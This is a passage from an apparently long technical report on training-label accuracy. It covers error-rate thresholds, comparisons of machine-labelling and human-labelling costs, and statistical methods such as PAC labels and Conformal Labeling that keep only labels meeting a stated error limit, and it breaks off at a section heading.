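A loss that small is hard to measure. On MATH-500, 0.3 points is one or two questions, while the score of a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of 1.8 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but detecting such a difference would still take many training runs or a far larger test. This may be one reason there is little evidence at low error rates.

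Patterned errors can also cause damage that barely changes an average score. If the wrong labels are concentrated in unit conversions, the trained model could lose 0.3 points overall and still fail most unit-conversion questions. A general benchmark with three such questions in 500 would hardly show it. The developer should therefore also test the trained model on the topics where the audit found errors, using answers that people have checked.

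## What does 98 percent accuracy mean, and when is it enough?

Few benchmarks would show the harm from 2% wrong labels, so a developer can't tell whether the labels were good enough by training a model on them. The developer has to decide based on the accuracy figure and what the labels are for.

### What 98 percent leaves behind

Reading just the 18,000 wrongly labelled pairs, at one a minute, would take a person 300 hours, and nobody knows which ones they are.

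If a class is rare, half of the pairs that a 98% accurate pipeline flags can be false positives. Suppose 2% of the resolved pairs contain dangerous medical advice, and the pipeline flags 98% of the dangerous pairs and 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag 17,640 of the 18,000 dangerous pairs, but also 17,640 of the 882,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be 50%.

Whether that matters depends on how the developer uses the flagged pairs. If the developer deletes them all, about 865,000 pairs remain, of which 360 (0.04%) are dangerous. This also removes 2% of the harmless pairs, which is usually an acceptable loss. But if the developer uses the flagged pairs to teach another model what dangerous advice looks like, half of the examples will be harmless.

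Errors also add up when an item needs several labels. If a solution has ten steps and the pipeline judges each step correctly 98% of the time, it judges all ten correctly in 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of solutions, assuming errors are independent. If they aren't, the share can range from 80%, when no two errors fall in the same solution, to 98%, when errors always occur together. To get 98% of whole solutions right with independent errors, the pipeline would need 99.8% accuracy on each step. Showing that level of per-step accuracy takes about 1,500 random checks with no errors.

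### A closer look at 108 out of 110

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained AI agents to search the web over many steps and answer with citations. Models wrote the training tasks and, for tasks with checkable answers, Python programs that score an answer against a list of criteria. People checked 110 of the programs' judgments and agreed with 108 (98.2%).

With only 110 judgments, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 93.6% to 99.8%. Both errors were wrong answers that the program accepted. Xie and colleagues don't report how many of the 110 answers were wrong, and the share of wrong answers that the program accepts depends heavily on that number.

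| Wrong answers among the 110 | Share accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3.6% | 0.4–12.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 1.2–32% |
| 11 | 18% | 2.3–52% |

Even the lowest of these rates could matter, because a model gets many chances to pass. The model that produced the example answers tried each task five times and could retry each failure three times, for up to 20 answers. If all 20 were wrong and the program accepted each wrong answer independently with a probability of 3.6%, it would accept at least one 52% of the time.

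A separate audit suggests that this rarely happened. People checked the final answers to 100 random tasks from the finished fine-tuning set and found all 100 correct, which puts the error rate below about 3%. This is better evidence about the training data than the 98.2% figure because it concerns the answers the agents learned from.

The audit of the fine-tuning set doesn't cover the data for reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues reserved the 864 tasks with checkable answers that the first model never completed for that stage. Some of these tasks are hard, but others may look impossible because their scoring programs wrongly reject good answers. When people inspected 50 scoring programs at an earlier stage, they found that six applied the criteria incorrectly. They found such problems in three of 100 programs in the finished fine-tuning set. Faulty programs are therefore probably more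 common among the 864 tasks than in the audited set.

Wrong answers also make up a larger share of the accepted answers when tasks are hard. If an agent answers 90% of questions correctly and the program accepts 3.6% of its wrong answers, only 0.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the agent answers 10% correctly, 25% of the accepted answers are wrong. Xie and colleagues point out that an error on one criterion affects only part of the score, since answers can earn partial credit. This limits the damage in reinforcement learning but not in fine-tuning, where they kept an answer to these tasks only if it got full marks.

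### Where do 95 and 98 percent come from?

Many thresholds come from contracts. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports on fieldwork in China, including nine weeks that one researcher spent working in an annotation centre. Clients typically required overall accuracy above 95%. One worker said some clients set 98% and others 99%, and that they approved a project if it reached their figure. Many workers saw the number as an "arbitrary production goal". Companies enforced accuracy with pay deductions, suspensions and unpaid retraining.

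Other accounts of the industry describe similar arrangements. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) puts quality requirements in service-level agreements and notes that quality statistics often determine pay, bonuses and penalties. Pripton, an American labelling company, sets a minimum accuracy of 96.5% in its refund policy. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), which draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, reports that companies measured quality by accuracy but sometimes skipped training annotators for a new project to finish it sooner.

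Speed targets at least start from a measurement. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes annotation centres where teams timed themselves on new work and proposed their average speed to the client as a target, which the client often raised.

A figure of 95% or 98% can also refer to an online worker's acceptance rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. Researchers who hire workers online often require a rate of at least 95%, according to *Quality Assured* (2024), which required 98% and more than 5,000 completed tasks. A client may accept a task without checking it closely, so a worker with a 98% acceptance rate doesn't necessarily get 98% of labels right.

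Dataset papers vary more in the accuracy they require. *MultiProSE* (2025), a set of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, discards the work of annotators who score below 70% on texts with known answers. *MultiWorldBench* sets a limit of 10% errors. *Cracks in the Foundation* applies the same limit separately to false detections and missed defects, and describes it as strict. Its accepted batches averaged about 3% false detections and 4% missed defects.

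None of these sources derives its threshold from the effect of wrong labels on a model. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) comes closest, by having project participants agree in writing on what the labels must achieve. Its example requires annotators to find more than 99% of the objects in a safety-critical class, and a missed object is grounds for rejecting the batch. The requirement identifies the error that matters most, but the 99% figure is still negotiated.

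A threshold of 95% or 98% can still be useful in a contract because both sides can test it, and a supplier who misses it has probably been careless. But reaching it doesn't show that the labels suit a particular use.

### Machine and human labels for the same money

One way to set an accuracy threshold is to estimate how many errors the pipeline can make before the same money would be better spent on human labels. *Minority Reports* (2025) takes a similar approach to choosing how many people should label each item, weighing the cost of another label against the gain in quality.

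If errors are random, a set of labels with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² times as many clean ones. Suppose that k machine labels cost as much as one human label, and that the error rates are m for the machine and h for people. The machine labels are the better buy if

k(1 − 2m)² > (1 − 2h)²

which means that m must be below

½ − (1 − 2h) / (2√k).

The table gives this limit for human labels that are wrong 5% of the time.

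| Machine labels for the price of one human label | Highest worthwhile machine error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 27.5% |
| 40 | 43% |

A human label can realistically cost about 40 times as much as an automated one. Pripton charges $25 an hour, so a one-minute check costs about 42 cents, while a pipeline might label a pair for a cent. By this rule, the developer should choose a pipeline that is wrong on 40% of pairs over a careful human annotator.

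That conclusion is hard to believe because the rule assumes random errors, which automated pipelines seldom make. The rule also assumes that the developer has enough items to label. A developer with only 10,000 pairs can't use the saving to label 400,000.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that outlines every object in an image matching a phrase such as "yellow school bus". Its main training set, one of the largest recent ones, has 146 million image-phrase pairs. A model draws the outlines, and AI verifiers check whether each outline is good and whether any object is missing. People correct the pairs that fail the check for missing objects.

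The verifiers matched the majority of human raters on 77.7% of outlines, compared with 75.0% for a single person. For missing objects, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%. Each rating had five or six options, so yes-or-no decisions would probably have matched more often. Although these figures are far below 98%, the finished model scored 48.8 on LVIS, a standard test, where the best earlier result was 38.5.

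The pipeline cut the annotators' time per pair from 90 seconds to 23, so they produced almost four times as many pairs in the same working hours. Carion and colleagues consider the quality similar because the verifiers do about as well as people, and if it is, the pipeline is clearly the better choice.

They also built a set of 1.7 billion pairs without human correction, and trained smaller test models on parts of both sets. The table shows scores on the kind of image that both sets cover. A test model trained without either set scored 21.5, and people scored about 63.

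| Added training data | Pairs, approximately | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the set with human correction | 1.5 million | 30.8 |
| 4% of the set with human correction | 5.8 million | 35.4 |
| 1% of the machine-only set | 17 million | 31.0 |
| 45% of the machine-only set | 765 million | 34.5 |

Matching one pair from the corrected set took about 12 machine-only pairs at the lower scores, and even 130 weren't quite enough at the higher scores. The ratio would stay roughly constant if the errors were random, so its rise suggests that the machine labels share errors that more of the same data doesn't fix. Carion and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the missing human correction. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the corrected set deliberately includes difficult cases and the shorter training runs may not have made full use of 765 million pairs.

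Machine-only labels worked better when mixed with corrected ones. In an experiment on food and drink, Carion and colleagues mixed new machine-verified data half and half with their general corrected data. Performance eventually caught up with that from human-verified food data, but a larger gap remained without the mixing. For the million pairs, this suggests spending some of the money on human labels even if the pipeline is much cheaper.

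### What does one wrong item cost?

Comparing whole sets of labels doesn't show which items to keep. To choose them, the developer needs to decide how many correctly labeled items are worth discarding to remove one mislabeled item.

Let r be the number of right items whose benefit one wrong item cancels out. If an item has a probability P of being right, keeping it helps on average when P is greater than r(1 − P), or

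P > r / (1 + r).

| Right items that one wrong item cancels (r) | Keep items at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 49 | 98% |

A developer who insists on 98% for every item is assuming that one wrong item does as much harm as 49 right ones do good. That may be justified, but it is a strong claim about the training process, and few people who use the figure are likely to have meant to make it.

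Random errors do much less harm than that. By the same discount as before, R right labels and W wrong ones are worth

(R − W)² / (R + W)

clean labels. Start with 1,000 clean labels and add three right ones and one wrong one. The set is now worth 1,002² / 1,004, which is 1,000 again. One wrong label cancels three right ones, so the developer should keep any group of items that is at least 75% right.

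When errors follow a pattern, the developer has to measure r by experiment. The developer could take several thousand human-labelled pairs and train one model on all of them, another on a smaller part, and a third on the full set with some typical pipeline errors added. If 100 such errors lower the score as much as removing 1,900 correct pairs, r is 19 and the threshold is 95%. The added errors have to be real errors found in an audit, because randomly altered labels would make the estimate of r too low.

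The threshold applies to each group of items the developer can tell apart, not to the average. For example, the pipeline that is wrong on 0.5% of its 810,000 high-confidence pairs and 15.5% of the other 90,000 is 98% accurate overall. If r is 3, both groups are worth keeping, but if r is 19, the developer should drop the second group or have people check it, even though the whole set is well above 95%.

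When most labels on a topic are wrong, no number of correct labels on other topics can make up for them, so that topic needs its own accuracy threshold.

By the same reasoning, human checking is worthwhile only if removing an error is worth more than the cost of finding it. At 42 cents per check and a 2% error rate, reviewers find one error for every $21 spent. In the group with 15.5% errors, they find one for about every $2.70. Both figures assume that reviewers catch every error.

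### Test sets need cleaner labels

Wrong labels in a test set can change which model appears to be better. If model A answers correctly but model B gives the same wrong answer as the label, B gets the point A deserves, which moves the gap between them by two points. In a test set of 100 items, two such labels could turn A's true two-point lead into a two-point lead for B.

In the worst case, a share e of wrong labels can shift the difference between two models by 2e. At 98% accuracy, that is four percentage points. To be sure which of two models is better when they differ by one point, a developer needs fewer than 0.5% wrong labels. Random errors distort the comparison far less, because they mostly affect both models alike. With two possible labels, they multiply the true difference by 1 − 2e, which reduces it by 4% when e is 2%.

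Model-made test labels bring results closer to the worst case, since a model trained on labels from the same source is likely to repeat that source's mistakes. Lobandi and colleagues measured this effect on their photographs of data-center hardware. They normally keep near-copies of test images, which are common on the web, out of the training data. When they allowed these copies in, a classifier's accuracy rose by 3.0 points when measured against model-made labels, but by less than 0.1 points against human labels.

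This is probably because a model that mislabels a photograph will usually mislabel its copy in the same way. The classifier learns the mistake from the copy in the training set, and repeating it then counts as correct against the model-made test label but not against the human label. The five classifiers that Lobandi and colleagues fine-tuned scored within 1.5 points of each other, so an artefact of 3.0 points could easily have changed their order.

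The human labels aren't fully independent either, because the annotators saw suggestions from the models that had made the training labels. One of those models, Qwen3.5, scored highest on the human-labelled test, at 66.2%. Gemma 3, which wasn't used to make the dataset, scored 59.8%. Some of that lead may come from annotators accepting Qwen3.5's suggestions, so Lobandi and colleagues flag its result.

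The same model-made labels were good enough to train on, even though they matched human labels for only 77.9% of the listed parts in this deliberately hard test set. When an image showed none of the 24 kinds of part, the model wrongly labeled one as present in about four of five cases. A classifier trained on the dataset reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for one trained only on earlier public collections, though much of that gain must come from having far more images of the right objects. A different type of classifier reached almost the same score, 64.0%, and Lobandi and colleagues suspect that label errors now limit accuracy.

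Human labels are also more affordable for a test set because it is small. At 42 cents per label, labelling 5,000 pairs three times each would cost about $6,300, while labelling each of the million pairs once would cost more than $400,000.

### A filter can be right to throw good items away

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for judging a filter that removes flawed items. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) used language models to write test questions for systems that search financial, legal and patent documents. One filter removed unsuitable facts from the documents, and another removed questions with logical faults. A question had to pass all five checks to be kept.

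Eight researchers then judged 480 items, half of which the filters had rejected.

| | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, and flawed according to people | 69 | 61 |
| Rejected, but sound | 51 | 59 |
| Kept, but flawed | 8 | 12 |
| Kept, and sound | 112 | 108 |
| Precision of the rejections | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| Flawed items caught, in this sample | 89.6% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy, in this sample | 75.4% | 70.4% |

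Cho and Lee accept that 49% of the rejected questions were sound, because keeping a flawed question would undermine the benchmark. Just over half of the rejected questions were flawed, so rejecting them all is right if a flawed question does at least as much harm as a sound one does good. A model can also easily write replacements for the sound questions that were lost.

The questions that passed the filters are more of a concern, because 12 of 120, or 10%, were flawed, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 17%. A later step picks the best of several versions of each question, which may lower that share. Cho and Lee report that the filters missed 20 flawed items, or 4.2% of 480, but half of those 480 were rejected items, which never reach the benchmark.

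The 83.6% is also unweighted, so it assumes the question filter normally rejects half of all questions. The filter would catch about 56% of the flawed questions if it normally rejects 20%, and about 95% if it rejects 80%.

When 10% of the questions that passed are flawed, keeping them all makes sense only if the harm from one flawed question is less than the benefit of nine sound ones. In a benchmark meant to separate closely matched systems, the harm could well be greater. The finished benchmark has 2,418 questions, few enough for people to read them all.

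## How can a pipeline keep only labels that meet a stated error limit?

Cho and Lee fixed their filters first, then measured how many flawed questions passed them. A developer can instead start with an error limit and use a human-labelled sample to determine which of the pipeline's labels to keep.

### Why a fixed confidence cut-off is not enough

Most models can give a confidence score with each label. A pipeline can meet a 10% error limit by keeping just the labels with more than 90% confidence, but only if at least 90% of those labels are right.

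Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, tested this rule on three sets of texts, using GPT-4o's labels above the confidence cut-off and human labels below it. Counting the human labels as correct, the finished sets had error rates of 2.95% for the political leaning of articles, 7.07% for misinformation and 10.13% for headlines' stance on global warming. In all three sets, 14–17% of the machine labels used were wrong, although GPT-4o's stated confidence in them was over 90%. The overall error rates differed mainly because its stated confidence was this high for 18% of the articles but 63% of the headlines.

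Checking a sample and picking the loosest cut-off at which the observed error is below the limit does not guarantee that the limit is met, because a sample is about as likely to understate the error as to overstate it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this method with GPT-4 judging which of two texts people preferred. The method reached the target agreement with people in 47.5% of 1,000 runs on summaries and 54.4% on chatbot answers. A guarantee therefore needs a safety margin that accounts for the developer trying many cut-offs.

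### Limiting errors in the whole dataset

Candès and colleagues produce what they call probably approximately correct (PAC) labels. With a chosen probability, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays within a chosen limit. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an error limit, say 2%, and a probability, say 95%.
2. Have people label a random sample of the dataset.
3. For each possible cut-off on the pipeline's uncertainty, count the sampled items at or below it that the pipeline got wrong. Divide by the size of the whole sample and calculate a 95% upper bound.
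4. Raise the cut-off from the lowest uncertainty until the bound first exceeds the limit.
5. Keep the pipeline's labels below that point and have people label everything else.

Suppose people check 1,000 of the 900,000 resolved pairs and find 20 wrong labels. With exact one-sided bounds, the result could look like this:

| Uncertainty of at most | Resolved pairs | Wrong labels in the sample | Upper bound, as a share of all 900,000 |
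|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700,000 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 810,000 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 850,000 | 9 | 1.6% |
| 30% | 880,000 | 15 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 900,000 | 20 | 2.9% |

With a 2% limit, the pipeline keeps 850,000 labels and people label the other 50,000. The sample's overall error rate was 2%, but 1,000 checks can't rule out a true rate of 2.9%. Strict limits need large samples even if the pipeline makes no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, a 0.5% limit requires about 600 checks before the pipeline can keep any labels.

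Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and a real dataset can have thousands of cut-offs, so some bounds may well fail, but only one of them determines whether the procedure can break the error limit. The number of wrong machine labels can only grow as the cut-off rises, so there is a first cut-off at which the true error exceeds the limit. The procedure can break the limit only by going past that cut-off, which happens only if the bound there is too low. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many cut-offs there are.

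The simplest formula for the bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample average, but it has the same weakness as the Wald interval when errors are rare. Candès and colleagues used a safer method for their main tests, which required an error rate of at most 5% with 95% probability. The table's last column gives the error rate that 95% of 1,000 runs did not exceed.

| Task | Error of machine labels alone | Human labels saved | Error in the finished set |
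|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

The method stayed within its error limit, but people still had to label 72–86% of the texts. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably save more human labeling. The savings also depend on how well a model's confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. ResNet-152, the even older image classifier that labeled the photographs, made more errors than GPT-4o did on misinformation but saved over three times as many human labels, because its confidence separated them much better.

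Better confidence scores can therefore greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. Candès and colleagues trained a program on a small labelled set to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to re-estimate the uncertainty. This saved 41.6% of the human labels for political leaning, compared with 13.8% for GPT-4o alone and 8.4% for Claude alone.

In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use two cut-offs to divide items between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and people. On MATH-500, this cut labelling costs by 78.5% compared with using only people, with an error rate below 5%. They argue that the bounds again need no correction, because raising either cut-off can only increase the error. But many pairs of cut-offs can be the first to exceed the limit, so the argument about a single critical bound doesn't automatically apply. A cautious developer would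 use stricter bounds or fix in advance the order in which to test the pairs.

### Limiting errors among accepted labels

A developer who plans to train only on machine labels needs to limit the errors among those labels. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025, revised November 2026), Huang, Liao and colleagues limit the average error. Their method, Conformal Labeling, compares each new label with the pipeline's known mistakes.

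People label n random items and find that the pipeline got n₀ of them wrong. For each unchecked item, the developer counts the known mistakes that had a lower uncertainty. If there are k of them and no ties, the item's p-value is

p = (k + v) / (n₀ + 1)

where v is a random number between 0 and 1. A small p-value means that the pipeline was more confident about this label than about nearly all of its known mistakes. If the label is in fact wrong, its uncertainty is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of mistakes. Its p-value will then be 0.05 or less only 5% of the time.

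The next step adapts a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The developer sorts the p-values of the m unchecked items from smallest to largest and finds the last position j at which

p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ α × (j / m) × (n + 1) / (n₀ + 1)

where α is the target error rate. The pipeline keeps the labels up to that position. The rule estimates how many wrong labels have a p-value this small and checks that they make up no more than a share α of the j labels kept.

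In the running example, people found 20 wrong labels in 1,000, so the estimated error rate is 21/1,001, or 2.1%. About 18,900 of the 899,000 unchecked pairs should then have wrong labels, and 45% of those, or about 8,500, should have p-values up to 0.45. If 850,000 pairs in total have p-values in that range, about 1% of them are wrong, which just meets a 1% target. The original procedure leaves out the 2.1% error rate, as if every label might be wrong. Here that would limit errors to about 0.02% instead of 1% and reject far more good labels.

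On MATH-L5, a set of hard maths problems, Conformal Labeling had an average error rate of 4.72% with a 5% target, while an older method called SGR averaged 11.32%. But SGR kept only 1.16% of the labels, or about five per run, so its 11.32% average is based on very few labels. In the eight other tests on maths and code, SGR's average error rate never exceeded 2.2%.

The model that answered the MATH-L5 problems got only 5.96% of them wrong. Conformal Labeling reduced the error rate to 4.72% among the labels it kept, but it rejected almost half of the labels, most of them correct. The 4.72% is an average over 1,000 runs, and a run that keeps no labels counts as having no errors. Judging by the reported shares of all labels and of correct labels that it kept, about 5.7% of all the labels kept across the runs were wrong.

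The method did better in other tests. With a 10% error target on ImageNet, it kept 73% of the labels from a classifier that was wrong on 23% of the images. On MATH-L5, with a 2.5% target, it kept 27% of one small model's correct labels when the uncertainty score was based on token probabilities, and 95% when the score was based on how often repeated answers to the same problem agreed. Part of this gain came from the majority answers being more accurate.

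Keeping the average error across runs within a limit doesn't guarantee that a single run will meet it, and most developers label their data once. Huang and colleagues found that with 1,000 human labels and a 10% target, 48% of runs on a multiple-choice test exceeded the target. In nine runs out of ten, the error rate was at most 11.4%, compared with 13.9% when they used 100 human labels.

The method can also keep too many labels when people find no mistakes in the sample. The p-values are then random, and the pipeline keeps every label if α(n + 1) is at least 1. With a 1% target, it would accept the whole corpus after a sample of 100 correct labels, even though that sample can't rule out a true error rate of almost 3%. If 2% of the pipeline's labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would still have a 13% chance of containing no errors.

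### Keeping only a judge's confident verdicts

Jung and colleagues offer a firmer guarantee about the labels a pipeline keeps. In their method, a judge model gives a verdict only when it is confident. With a chosen probability, people disagree with no more than a stated share of those verdicts.

To find the cut-off, the developer starts at the highest confidence level and takes the sampled items that reach it. The developer then computes an exact upper bound, as for an audit, on the share of these items where the judge disagrees with people. If the bound is within the limit, the developer lowers the cut-off a step and repeats the check, stopping the first time the bound exceeds the limit. As with PAC labels, the method breaks its limit only if the bound is below the true disagreement rate at the first cut-off where that rate exceeds the limit.

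The first cut-off has to include enough items for the test to pass. With a 90% probability, passing requires at least 22 verdicts without a disagreement for a 10% error limit, and at least 114 for a 2% limit.

Jung and colleagues measure confidence by prompting the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of human choices, and averaging the probabilities it gives. On one dataset, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10.

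They also pass doubtful items to stronger judges, from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. They set each judge's cut-off using only sampled items that the earlier judges left undecided, since those are the items it will judge. With three judges and a 10% overall risk of failure, each judge is allotted a third of that risk. If every judge stays within the error limit, the combined verdicts do too, because their error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates.

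The table shows results over 1,000 runs, each using 500 human-labelled comparisons to set the cut-offs. The fixed cut-off keeps GPT-4's label whenever the model's confidence reaches the target.

| | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the target, fixed cut-off | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| Runs that met the target, *Trust or Escalate* | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of items judged, fixed cut-off | 89.6% | 95.2% |
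| Share of items judged, *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 63.2% |

The method met its target about as often as promised but left roughly two in five items without a verdict. People also agreed with each other less on those items, so the judges mostly abstained where the choice was hard. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts on chatbot answers. Even so, the method cost almost three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item when each judge was prompted five times. With one prompt per judge, it cost about a third less than asking GPT-4.

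All three judges are now old. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeated the test with newer judges and a confidence score learned from data. The verdicts met an 85% target in 94.8%, 92.7%, 79.2% and 51.6% of runs on four datasets. If the allowed risk was again 10%, at least 90% of runs had to meet the target, so the guarantee failed on the last two datasets. A developer should therefore check the accepted labels with a fresh random sample.

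Other successors change what the judge does. *SCOPE* (2026) uses an uncertainty score that offsets some of the judge's biases. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees for judge models cover only choices between two options. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which deals with factual answers, is the closest to the running example. Its judge searches the web when unsure and abstains only if it is still unsure.

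### What each guarantee covers

All three methods could keep the same 850,000 labels in the running example, but the sample of 1,000 supports a different claim under each.

| | PAC labels | Conformal Labeling | *Trust or Escalate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Wrong labels in the whole set, human labels included | Wrong labels among those kept | Disagreement with people among verdicts kept |
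| How firmly | With a chosen probability | On average over many runs | With a chosen probability |
| Lowest limit at which the 850,000 labels can stay | 1.6%, with 95% probability | 1.0% | 1.7%, with 95% probability |

The figures are close here because the pipeline keeps 94% of the labels. When it keeps fewer, a limit on the whole set allows a higher error rate among the machine labels. If the limit is 2%, up to 4% of the machine labels can be wrong when machines label half of the items, and up to 20% when they label a tenth. Huang and colleagues applied PAC labelling to ImageNet with a 5% limit and a weaker classifier than ResNet-152, and 12.9% of the machine labels were wrong.

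This is not a problem if the developer trains on the whole set, including the human labels. For training on the machine labels alone, the kind of limit in *Trust or Escalate* is safest, because it covers exactly those labels and holds with high probability for a single run.

None of the three limits applies to each subject separately. In one test of Conformal Labeling, the error rate met a 10% target overall but exceeded it on questions about machine learning. Running the method separately for each subject solved this, but every subject then needs its own human-labelled sample.

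### When the corpus changes

All three methods need correct reference labels, because if people make the same mistake as the pipeline, the pipeline's label is counted as correct. They also need a sample that represents the items they will be used on.

For PAC labels, the sample comes from the dataset itself, so the guarantee holds however varied the dataset is. It does not hold when the developer reuses the cut-off on new items. Suppose a new source supplies 100,000 pairs, 90,000 of them fall below the old cut-off, and 5% of those labels are wrong. The new batch then has an error rate of 4.5%, more than twice the 2% limit, and the procedure would not detect it.

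Conformal Labeling fails if new mistakes look different from the known ones or are more common. If the pipeline is wrong twice as often with the same spread of confidence, the error rate among accepted labels roughly doubles. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off for an image classifier on ordinary photographs and applied it to artificially brightened ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 53%, but the error rate among accepted labels rose only to 5.6–5.9%, against a 5% target. It probably rose so little because the classifier also became less confident. A new data source that led to confident mistakes would raise the error rate more.

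Jung and colleagues set their cut-offs on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The verdicts still met the 85% target in 91% of runs, though the share of items judged fell from 63% to 55%. Switching groups was a mild change because both came from the same collection of conversations. Updating the judge model could matter more, since the old cut-off would then apply to a different confidence score.

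Conditions can also change within one dataset if people label it in order. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) divided a microscope image of a pancreas with over 100,000 cells into 206 regions. The mix of cell types changed abruptly from region to region, and so did the model's scores for cells of the same type. A cut-off set using the first few regions would have been unreliable for the rest.

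Their remedy is to keep checking the model against experts, who label a random 10% of every batch. The model lists the plausible types for each cell, and a cell skips expert review if its list has no more than one entry. If the lists omit the true type too often, later lists become longer, and otherwise they become shorter. In tests on three tissues, the error rate stayed below the 10% target and up to 70% of cells skipped review. The target again covers all cells, so if 70% skip review, it would allow errors in about 14% of the cells that skip it. The target also holds only in the long run, and errors can exceed it for a while after a sudden change.

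*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit the share of a pipeline's errors that escape human review. People check every label below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. Finding an error above the threshold raises the threshold sharply, and finding one below lowers it slightly.

For example, if people spot-check 5% of the labels above the threshold and at most 10% of errors may escape, the rule raises the threshold 170 times as far for an error found above it as it lowers it for an error found below. The threshold settles when people find one error above it for every 170 below. Because people check only 1 in 20 labels above the threshold, that one error represents about 20, of which 19 escape. That is 10% of the 190 total errors, 20 above the threshold and 170 below.

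This works on average without any assumption about how the data change, but it assumes that the reviewers are always right. The resulting error rate depends on how often the pipeline is wrong. If 10% of errors escape, a pipeline that is wrong on 2% of items leaves 0.2% wrong labels, and one that is wrong on 38% leaves 3.8%. Gibbs and colleagues also give a version that limits wrong labels as a share of all items, which better suits a pipeline with rare errors. Both versions need reviewers available as labels arrive, so they are most useful for a pipeline that runs continuously. For a million existing pairs, shuffling them and drawing one random sample is simpler.

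## What should be done with items the pipeline cannot resolve?

Any method that keeps only reliable labels leaves some items unlabeled, 100,000 in the running example. The easiest option is to delete them and report 98% accuracy on the rest. How much harm that does depends on why the pipeline gave no label and what the dataset is for.

### Five causes

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
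| The item is ambiguous | "How large is Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state | Clarify the rules, or keep more than one label |
| It is hard but has an answer | A long proof with one subtle gap | Ask an expert or a stronger model |
| Information is missing | A question about a diagram that isn't in the file | Find the diagram, or drop the pair |
| The labels don't fit | A two-part answer that is half right | Add a label, or split the item |
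| The software failed | A request timed out, or a program couldn't read the model's reply | Run it again |

Rerunning failed requests costs little, so the developer should do that first. A person can then read a random sample of 200 of the remaining pairs and note why each one is unresolved. This is enough to estimate each cause's share of the remaining pairs to within about seven percentage points.

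*GitReq* (Kamal, Kabir and Islam, 2026) gives such a count for texts from software developers' discussions on GitHub. Three or four experts sorted each text into one of eight categories, such as security or performance. Of 8,554 texts, 100 served as a pilot and 2,437 had no majority label. Group discussion settled 285 of those, and the researchers excluded the other 2,152.

| Reason for exclusion | Texts | Share |
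|---|---|---|
| Too unclear to classify | 803 | 37% |
| Several concerns in one text | 706 | 33% |
| Mostly code | 421 | 20% |
| Annotators still disagreed | 222 | 10% |

Only a tenth of the exclusions were disagreements that discussion couldn't settle. The 706 texts with several concerns were excluded because the scheme allowed only one label per text. Allowing several would have raised the share of texts kept from about 75% to 83%. The 421 texts of code seem to be partly a software problem, because an earlier program should have removed blocks of code.

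Ambiguity can come from the instructions as well as the item. In its interview questions, *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls a case ambiguous if vague instructions leave several correct ways to label it, and separates such cases from annotator errors, impossible cases and subjective cases. The developer is responsible for fixing vague instructions, for example by adding a rule that an answer counts as correct if it is right on any reasonable reading.

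In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers revised the guidelines after annotators tried about 50 pilot items. Five people then labelled each item, and all five gave different labels on only about 1% of items. The paper concludes that the remaining disagreements reflect real boundary cases. The low rate is weak evidence for this, because complete disagreement can be rare even by chance. Five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time. It is more convincing if agreement rises when the guidelines change, as it did among Nakamura and colleagues when they relabelled political texts.

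Annotators can also record why they cannot label an item as they work. In *PAC Bench*, a test of what AI models understand about handling objects, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) gave annotators the options "Don't Apply", for a label that doesn't fit the object, and "Don't Know", for a photograph that doesn't show enough. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, a senior reviewer sorted 57 inconsistently labelled items out of 1,500, removing 21 because the question was faulty and keeping 36 with a flag because they were valid but fitted more than one category.

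### How far can the missing labels move the result?

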